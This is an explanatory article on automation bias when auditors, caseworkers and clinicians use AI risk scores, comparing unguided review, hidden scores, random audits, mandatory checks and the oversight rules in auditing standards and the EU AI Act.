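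The doctor's diagnoses also influenced the AI's. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A language model that is given the auditor's notes before it produces an opinion is therefore a poor second reviewer. The office should run the model before the audit and hide the result from the auditor, which is easy in a system like Austria's, where the score already exists when the case goes out.

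The biggest gain from trying first comes from an experiment with puzzles. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two famous brain teasers. People who could ask ChatGPT for help from the start got 49% right, while those who could first try alone got 67%. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so relying on it more was always better, and those who had tried first used about twice as many prompts. Trying first seems to have made people more willing to seek help, but the experiment can't show how well it protects them from a wrong answer.

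### A third opinion only when auditor and model disagree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested separate judgments on a much larger scale in *Beyond AI advice*. In their procedure, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI independently answer a yes-or-no question. If they agree, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides.

Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure using ten existing datasets, which contained 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with the answers of every pair of people who had judged it unaided, and calculated how often the procedure would have given the right answer. They compared this with how often people were right after seeing the AI's advice.

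| Task | Gain over AI advice, in points | 95% interval | Cases needing a third opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 6.6 | 3.0 to 10.3 | 49% |
| Predicting rearrest | 5.8 | 4.6 to 7.1 | 38% |
| Skin cancer (20 dermatologists) | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 4.6 | 1.1 to 7.8 | 42% |
| Skin cancer (109 dermatologists) | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 33% |
| False headlines | 3.0 | −4.2 to 9.9 | 48% |
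| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 20% |
| Book reviews | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 25% |
| Beer reviews | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 | 30% |

Separate judgments did better in all ten datasets, though in four of them the interval includes zero. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (interval 3.73 to 5.27). More than 60% of the cases were predictions of rearrest, where the gain was large, so the simple average of the ten gains is lower, at 3.4 points. Explaining the AI's answers did not usually eliminate the difference. In 16 comparisons with explained advice, separate judgments did better in 11, about as well in two and worse in three. All three were on the hotel reviews, where people on their own were barely better than chance.

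The gain came from cases where the AI was right, which is not the usual argument for keeping auditors independent. In about 210 of 1,000 typical cases, the AI was right and the person disagreed with it. People who received the AI's advice adopted it in 34% of these cases (71 right answers), while an independent second person sided with the AI in 71% (149). In another 130 cases, the AI was wrong and the person disagreed with it. People who received the advice kept their own correct answer in 80% of these (104 right answers), while the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47% (61). Using an independent second person therefore produced 78 more right answers where the AI was right and 43 fewer where it was wrong.

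Separate judgments therefore gave less protection against the AI's mistakes. Across all cases, they did 10.4 points better than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. The AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time. If the two gaps stayed the same, separate judgments would lose their overall advantage once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%. A taxpayer wrongly flagged by the model would have a better chance with an auditor who tends to ignore advice.

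Berger and colleagues also give a formula that an office could use for planning. If *a* is the share of files an auditor judges correctly and *m* the model's share, and their errors are unrelated:

accuracy with a third opinion = *am* + *a*²(1 − *m*) + *a*(1 − *a*)*m*

The formula's terms cover the files where the first auditor and the model are both right, those where both auditors are right and the model is wrong, and those where the model and the second auditor are right and the first auditor is wrong. With auditors at 70% accuracy and the model at 80%, the total is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%, and the second auditor is needed on 38% of files. The formula assumes that the second auditor does equally well whether the model is right or wrong. In the data, however, the second person was right in 71% of disputes where the AI was right and 47% of those where it was wrong. Cases that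 are hard for a model are often hard for people too, so an office that relies on the formula will overestimate how accurate its findings will be.

The reanalysis also provides less evidence about unguided review than it may seem to. In six of the ten datasets, the people who received advice had already judged the same cases alone, so Berger and colleagues were comparing separate judgments with something close to an unguided review followed by disclosure. The poor results came from the disclosure step, because people stuck to their first answers. Only the datasets of reviews and headlines compared separate groups who judged with and without the AI's output.

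The procedure also used an extra person in about a third of cases, while the people with advice had no colleague to consult. When the extra person was among the weakest performers, separate judgments did one to three points worse than advice, but with one of the strongest, they did about six to 17 points better. An office should therefore have senior auditors settle the disagreements. It should also send them some undisputed files, because an auditor who receives only disputed ones can guess that either the model or a colleague has found something.

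### Sequential unmasking

Forensic laboratories use a form of unguided review called sequential unmasking. A DNA sample from a crime scene may be damaged or contain several people's DNA, so a faint signal could be a genetic marker or noise. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may interpret the signal as a marker if the suspect has that marker, and as noise otherwise. The analyst therefore interprets the crime-scene sample first, records the interpretation, and only then sees the suspect's profile. In a stricter version, linear sequential unmasking, examiners also record how confident they are, and the laboratory restricts later changes.

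A DNA analyst loses little by waiting to see the suspect's profile, because it doesn't help determine what the crime-scene sample contains. A tax auditor may lose more by waiting to see the comparison with similar firms. That comparison is evidence about the building firm's sales, while the score and the €50,000 figure are conclusions.

An office could therefore release the output in stages. The auditor would start with the file and the comparison figures, record a result, then see the marked areas, and see the predicted amount last. The auditor of the building firm would notice the unusual purchases during the first pass and might reach €30,000 before seeing the predicted €50,000. *It Depends on the Timing*, an experiment with teams developing a new product, gives some support for sharing facts early. Teams made better decisions when a chatbot gave them critical information in the first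 half of the task rather than the second. The office would have to show the same set of comparisons for every firm, because showing only the purchases would point the auditor to the sales account, much as marking it would.

### Stubbornness, carelessness and cost

The first judgment can become an anchor, and researchers have tested this objection more than any other. The veterinary radiologists revised 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's, and people in the ten datasets accepted correct advice against their own view only 34% of the time. Recording an answer first may also make people more confident. When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the flags from the start wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who had answered first. The main counterexample is Yin and colleagues' experiment, where having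 diagnosed first helped physicians benefit more from good advice that contradicted their own view.

Auditors also still see other people's conclusions when the model's output is hidden. Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008) point out in *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments* that auditors often receive management's conclusions before they gather the evidence to check them. A tax return similarly gives the auditor the taxpayer's conclusions, and without the model's prediction, the taxpayer's figure is the only anchor left.

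An auditor who knows the model's output is coming may also do the first pass carelessly, though there is little evidence on this. In the trial with 70 doctors, six of the 43 who were supposed to answer before the AI did not always follow the procedure, and some gave the AI the case without their own answers. In the experiment with two brain teasers, people who knew that help would follow got 38% right on their first attempt, slightly more than the 33% in a group that never got any help, so they don't seem to have tried less hard. That result may not carry over to audits, which take days rather than minutes. An office could test its own auditors by disclosing the output on a random half of the files, without saying in advance which half. Asking for something specific in the first pass, such as a rating of each risk factor, would also help, since a careless auditor can write "no findings" without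 opening an account.

The drawbacks of reviewing the case first depend on what the audit office already does. The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they answered first. Among the doctors who followed the procedure, those who went first took 723 seconds per case, about 15% more than the 631 seconds taken when the AI went first. Where auditors already have to do a full-scope review, as in Austria, an unguided review mostly changes the order of the work and adds a second look at some accounts. In a short audit, it leads to more missed errors because it uses up hours on accounts that are probably clean.

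Across the ten datasets, separate judgments needed about 34 extra reviews per 100 cases and produced, on a simple average, 3.4 more right answers, or one for every ten extra reviews. If a company audit takes 40 hours, each additional right answer takes 400 more hours of an auditor's time. That may be worthwhile before a large tax claim but not for an employee's tax return.

It is unclear whether any audit body has made an unguided review compulsory and measured the effect. An office could measure it by randomly assigning files to two groups. In one, auditors would review the file before seeing the model's output, and in the other they would see the output first. Another auditor, who has seen neither the output nor the first result, would then establish the right answer for a sample from each group. Even if unguided reviews did not improve the final results, the office could keep doing them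 on a few randomly chosen files to count the errors the model did not mark and to collect unbiased training data.

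## Other safeguards, and what standards and law require

An unguided review takes time and protects only the auditor's first judgment. An office can also mix random cases with the flagged ones, keep the score from the investigator, require certain checks in every file, or show predictions only for some cases. Professional standards and law mostly call for people to be aware of the bias instead.

### Random cases among the flagged ones

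An office that audits only flagged cases cannot tell how many errors its model misses. Suppose it picks 200 unflagged cases at random, audits them thoroughly and finds errors in 10. The estimated error rate is 10 ÷ 200 = 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 9%. If the office has 10,000 unflagged cases, the best estimate is that 500 contain errors, but the true number could plausibly be from 270 to 900.

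To narrow the interval to about one point either side, the office would need roughly 1,800 random cases. Even 200 company audits of 40 hours each take 8,000 hours, or about five auditors working for a year. Random audits take much less time when each check is short, and an office with long audits could spread the sample over several years if its model and its taxpayers do not change much over that time.

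Random checks can also show how many errors auditors miss in the unmarked parts of a flagged file. Suppose auditors report errors in 2% of the unflagged areas, and a thorough second check of a random sample of 200 such areas finds errors in 5%. The auditors are catching about 40% of the errors there, though the sample is consistent with anything from 22% to 74%. An office needs this share to judge how far the feedback loop has distorted its training data.

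The comparison works best if auditors don't know which cases were chosen at random. Suppose 15% of flagged cases and 5% of random ones contain fraud, so the model is three times as good as chance. Auditors who know which are which might catch 90% of the frauds in the flagged cases but only 60% in the random ones, because they expect to find nothing there. The records would then show fraud in 13.5% of flagged cases and 3% of random ones, and the model would look four and a half times as good as chance.

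Hidden random cases also give auditors a reason to look for an innocent explanation, since any file may have been chosen at random. At the same rates, if half the files are random, 10% of all files contain fraud. If only one in ten is random, 14% do, almost the same as if the model had flagged every file.

### Hiding the score from the investigator

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) both mixes random cases with high-risk ones and hides the risk scores from the employees who review them. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance before their first payment. A model scores these requests and refers the riskiest to an employee, who approves or declines them. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the tool from December 2025, the employee also receives control-group cases, sees no risk rating,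 and does not learn that the model made the referral.

DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion, and reports that the model was around three times as effective as a random sample at identifying fraud risk. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if the employee then refuses payment. If employees could see the score, some might refuse because of it, and the model's measured accuracy would partly reflect its influence on them. Hiding the score largely avoids this, though a refusal still does not prove that the claimant was dishonest.

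The fairness assessment found that the model referred some age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, although employees refused a smaller share of those referrals. The department decided to retrain the model. If employees had seen the model's scores and followed them, their refusals might have matched the scores and hidden the problem.

The department does not say what share of the referrals are random. An employee who knows that most come from fraud controls can still treat every referral as suspicious.

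The campaign group Foxglove began investigating a DWP algorithm in 2021 with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People, hoping to challenge it in court. In *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, Foxglove reports that caseworkers do not see the risk score and receive a random mix of high-score and low-score cases. It concludes that the algorithm "does not influence the outcome of the caseworker's review". That may be true once a case reaches a caseworker, but the algorithm still affects who gets reviewed. If it refers one group twice as often as another, that group will face more delays and probably more mistaken refusals, even if every caseworker is fair.

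Allegheny County in Pennsylvania hides its model's score from the people who investigate the cases it helps to select. Since 2016, the county's child welfare office has used a score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Call screeners and their supervisors see the score or a warning derived from it, but investigators and caseworkers never do, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that this was "so as not to bias them". In 2019 the courts could not see the score either, but the county was considering changing this policy, according to the department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Austria's tax office, by contrast, passes its model's output on to the auditor.

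Withholding the score from investigators also gave the county a way to evaluate the tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that after the tool's introduction, investigators more often found that a child needed further help. The score could not have influenced these findings because the investigators had not seen it. Under the first version of the tool, about 39% of newly investigated referrals led to services, roughly five percentage points more than in a comparable earlier year.

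Hiding the score doesn't rule out the effects of other changes over the same period. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, a later evaluation found that the county opened 20% fewer new cases, but also found a similar fall among the more serious reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score. The county now calls the tool's effect on case openings inconclusive.

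The call screeners remain open to influence. When a household with a child under 16 gets one of the highest scores, the screen shows a "high-risk protocol" instead of a number and selects an investigation by default. Supervisors can change the selection, but some screeners told researchers that they were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. The default's effect is limited, though. Under the first version, the county investigated only 61% of the referrals marked as "mandatory", compared with 31% of those with low scores.

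Hiding the score does the least harm when the investigator makes the same checks whatever the reason for the referral, as with a request for an advance. A company auditor needs more help deciding where to look, so an office might provide comparisons with similar firms but withhold the score and the predicted amount.

### Checks that every file gets

A rule can send auditors to an unmarked area without making them search the whole file. The manual of the IRS, the US tax agency, sets minimum requirements for examining income, including checks called minimum income probes. For individuals who run a business, these include an analysis of the firm's financial ratios and a mandatory check for income from online trade. The manual allows exceptions and deviations. In a separate chapter, revised in August, the IRS (2025) tells examiners to check whether the taxpayer has filed all other required federal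 returns, such as those for employment tax.

In the hypothetical building firm, a ratio check could reveal the unrecorded jobs through unusual material purchases. It would not find the private renovation in the repairs account, because that is a false expense, not missing income. A minimum check therefore protects against errors of omission only in the areas it covers. It can also cause new omissions, as the strict checklist did for the novices.

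Whether a required check of unflagged areas is worth the time depends on what the auditor would otherwise do. In the invented office, an hour on an area gives a 50% chance of finding any error that remains there, so auditors who spend 100 hours on unflagged areas, one hour on each, find 2.5 errors. If they have already spent two hours on each flagged area, they would find 3.75 errors in another 100 hours there, so the requirement leads them to find 1.25 fewer. If they have already spent three hours on each, they would find only 1.9 in another 100 hours, so the requirement leads them to find about 0.6 more. The requirement is most useful for auditors who would otherwise keep searching flagged areas long after finding the likely errors.

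Taxpayers can also learn what is on a fixed list and cheat elsewhere. An office could keep a few fixed checks for every file and add one or two at random, which would also provide data on areas the model seldom flags.

### Choosing which predictions to show

The radiologists who read X-rays with an AI system did better when the system was highly confident and worse when it was uncertain. This suggests showing some predictions and withholding others. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised January 2026) proposes a way to choose which ones to show. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment.

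The method requires calibrated predictions, which means, for example, that 70% of the statements the AI rates as 70% likely to be true are true. For each prediction *x*, the researchers measure *V*(*x*), the share of cases that people judge correctly after seeing *x*. Someone who always followed the AI would be right in max(*x*, 1 − *x*) of cases. If *V*(*x*) is at least that high, people should decide with the prediction in front of them; otherwise, the AI should decide.

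The researchers call *V* a sufficient statistic because a designer who knows it, and knows how often each prediction occurs, can calculate how well a policy will work without a theory of how people think and without trying out every possible policy. This assumes that people respond to a given prediction in the same way whatever the policy on other cases.

To measure *V*, the researchers asked 1,501 people from an online panel to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the internet and earned more for accurate answers. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, participants were right 62% of the time, so they added substantial information. When the AI gave it about 81%, they were right 79% of the time and would have done slightly better by following the AI. The best policy was to show people the prediction when it was between 33% and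 69% and leave the other cases to the AI.

A second group then tried five policies:

| Policy | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People decide without predictions | 68.9% |
| People decide and see every prediction | 72.3% |
| People decide and see one of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without predictions | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with predictions | 74.9% |

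The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Most of the gain came from dividing the cases well between the AI and people. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions on the rest added 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A tax office may not be able to let a model decide. In Austria, only the auditing bodies impose claims, so only the first three rows apply. In those rows, seeing predictions raised accuracy by more than three points, and three risk levels worked as well as exact percentages. An office that wants auditors to see a risk score could therefore try showing it as a red, yellow or green light, though auditors may not respond as the participants in the experiment did.

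The experiment also had people judge only one thing at a time, so it could not measure errors of omission. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was 50% certain. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort hardly reduced accuracy, but in an audit, the auditor might have spent the lost time on an account the AI had not marked.

To use the method, an office would need to know the right answer for a sample of cases at each risk level. The people who establish those answers should not have seen the model's output.

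### Warnings and training

Telling people that a system makes mistakes seems to make them check its output more. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants used an AI dashboard to select job applicants. Some first read about possible system errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest received only general information. Those who read about errors checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly, but those reminded of their responsibility did not. Participants who checked more also chose better-suited applicants, but this is a correlation, and careful people may be more likely to do both.

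This result raises doubts about using the auditor's signature as a safeguard. A signature makes somebody responsible, but if auditors react as these participants did, reminding them of their responsibility will not make them examine the model's output more closely.

A warning can also address the wrong problem. The fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute almost entirely to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements the fact-checkers called definitely false, 29% were true. A warning for people like this needs to cover their own mistakes as well as the model's. The radiologists had instead undervalued the AI's evidence, so an audit office would have to measure which of these errors its own auditors make.

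*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public. Their training and experience did not seem to make them more likely to follow correct advice, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. These results suggest that resisting bad advice and accepting good advice are separate skills, but they can't isolate the effect of training, because cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

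Doctors remain vulnerable to automation bias even after substantial training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 14 points.

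If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, it came to about 28 points in each. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice, so some of the gap may be help from the good advice rather than harm from the bad. The trial also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the bias.

People's own reports of what they learned are a weak guide to what they know. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that, in a survey a few months after the tool's introduction, 94% of call screeners said they understood what the score predicted and 89% said they understood the content of the data behind it. Yet researchers who later interviewed screeners found that they did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted those data. Some had rerun the tool with slightly different data to work out how it calculated the score.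 The survey and the interviews may have involved different screeners, but an office should still test what its auditors can do as well as ask whether they feel prepared.

Specific instruction, like the guidance for junior auditors with prefilled forms, looks more promising than a general warning. Tax auditors could also practise on misleading scores, as the Colorado teams did. Their training could use closed files with some correct flags and some wrong ones, so that they learn when to follow the model and when to doubt it.

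### What auditing standards ask for

Auditing standards mention automation bias but prescribe little to counter it. ISA 220 (Revised), the international standard on managing the quality of an individual audit, lists it among the biases that can affect auditors' professional judgment. Its definition is close to the one in IFAC's guidance. The passage is in the standard's explanatory material, which helps auditors apply the requirements but adds none. The passage suggests alerting the team to situations where bias is more likely and involving more experienced people.

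The international ethics code for accountants describes the bias in the same terms. It suggests seeking advice, consulting others and training people to recognise bias. If accountants intend to use the output of technology, the code also requires them to determine whether that output is appropriate for the purpose. An auditor could meet that requirement with a generally reliable model and still accept its mistake in a particular file.

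In June 2025, the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance on AI in audits and a review of six large firms. The review found that the firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. Without such data, a firm cannot tell whether its auditors rely on a tool too much or too little.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board amended its standards on technology-assisted analysis for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. When auditors use this kind of analysis to select items for investigation, they must consider, among other things, whether the items reveal a misstatement or a risk they had not identified. This should help when an auditor sees a warning sign but is inclined not to pursue it, as many did with inherited charts. It helps less when the error is in an item the analysis did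 not select.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design and supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on that output too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

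Most tools for choosing tax audits probably fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary tax administration, and according to its introductory text, systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as law enforcement systems. A tool for criminal investigations of tax fraud could still qualify as high-risk. The list does include systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. A benefit agency in the EU may therefore have to meet Article 14 even when a tax office does not.

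The duties are not yet in force, even for the AI systems they will cover. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

EU data protection law already gives individuals a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that have legal effects and are based solely on automated processing. Kupfer and colleagues cite the view that passively approving the output is not enough oversight, and that the person has to actively assess and verify it. But this right protects individuals, so a company whose tax audit began with a model cannot rely on it in the same way.

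### Whether a duty to be aware changes anything

The experiment with job applicants gives some support to a duty to make auditors aware of automation bias, because information about system errors led to more checking. But an office could meet such a duty with a general notice on the screen, and no experiment has shown that such a notice improves tax auditors' findings. An auditor can also be aware of automation bias and still not know which flag is wrong. Article 14's reference to automation bias covers only over-reliance, although many people in these experiments relied too little on good advice.

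Measures that change the work have a clearer purpose. A hidden score cannot influence the investigator, a required check sends the auditor to a particular area, and auditing random cases helps measure what the model misses. These measures do not guarantee better findings, but an outside inspector could confirm that an office uses them. It is much harder to confirm that an auditor remained aware of a bias while reading a file.

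The AI Act does prescribe a procedure for one group of high-risk systems, those that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A similar rule for large tax claims would have to specify what the second auditor may see, because an auditor who had seen the same prediction might repeat the first auditor's mistake.

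US courts generally presume that an IRS determination is correct, and the taxpayer has to show otherwise. Another legal remedy is to withdraw this presumption from algorithmic determinations, which would make it riskier for the agency to rely on a model. Kovacev, in *Drop the Presumption of Correctness for Flawed IRS Algorithms*, argues that agents and judges may defer to an algorithm even after being told not to rely on it. One example is the reasonable cause assistant, a program that helps IRS staff decide whether a taxpayer's excuse is good enough to avoid a penalty. Kovacev thinks the best remedy is for the IRS to follow an existing federal policy on transparency and accountability. Until it does, he says, courts should not presume that its algorithmic determinations are correct.

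This would give the IRS a reason to document evidence that supports a finding independently of the model. But it would help only taxpayers who dispute their bills, and it would not address errors of omission. Courts would also have to decide what counts as an algorithmic determination. A model that only selected the company for audit contributed much less than one that supplied the amount, but a predicted amount can influence a bill even if the auditor wrote all the reasoning. Without a record of what the auditor saw and when, a court would struggle to tell these cases apart.
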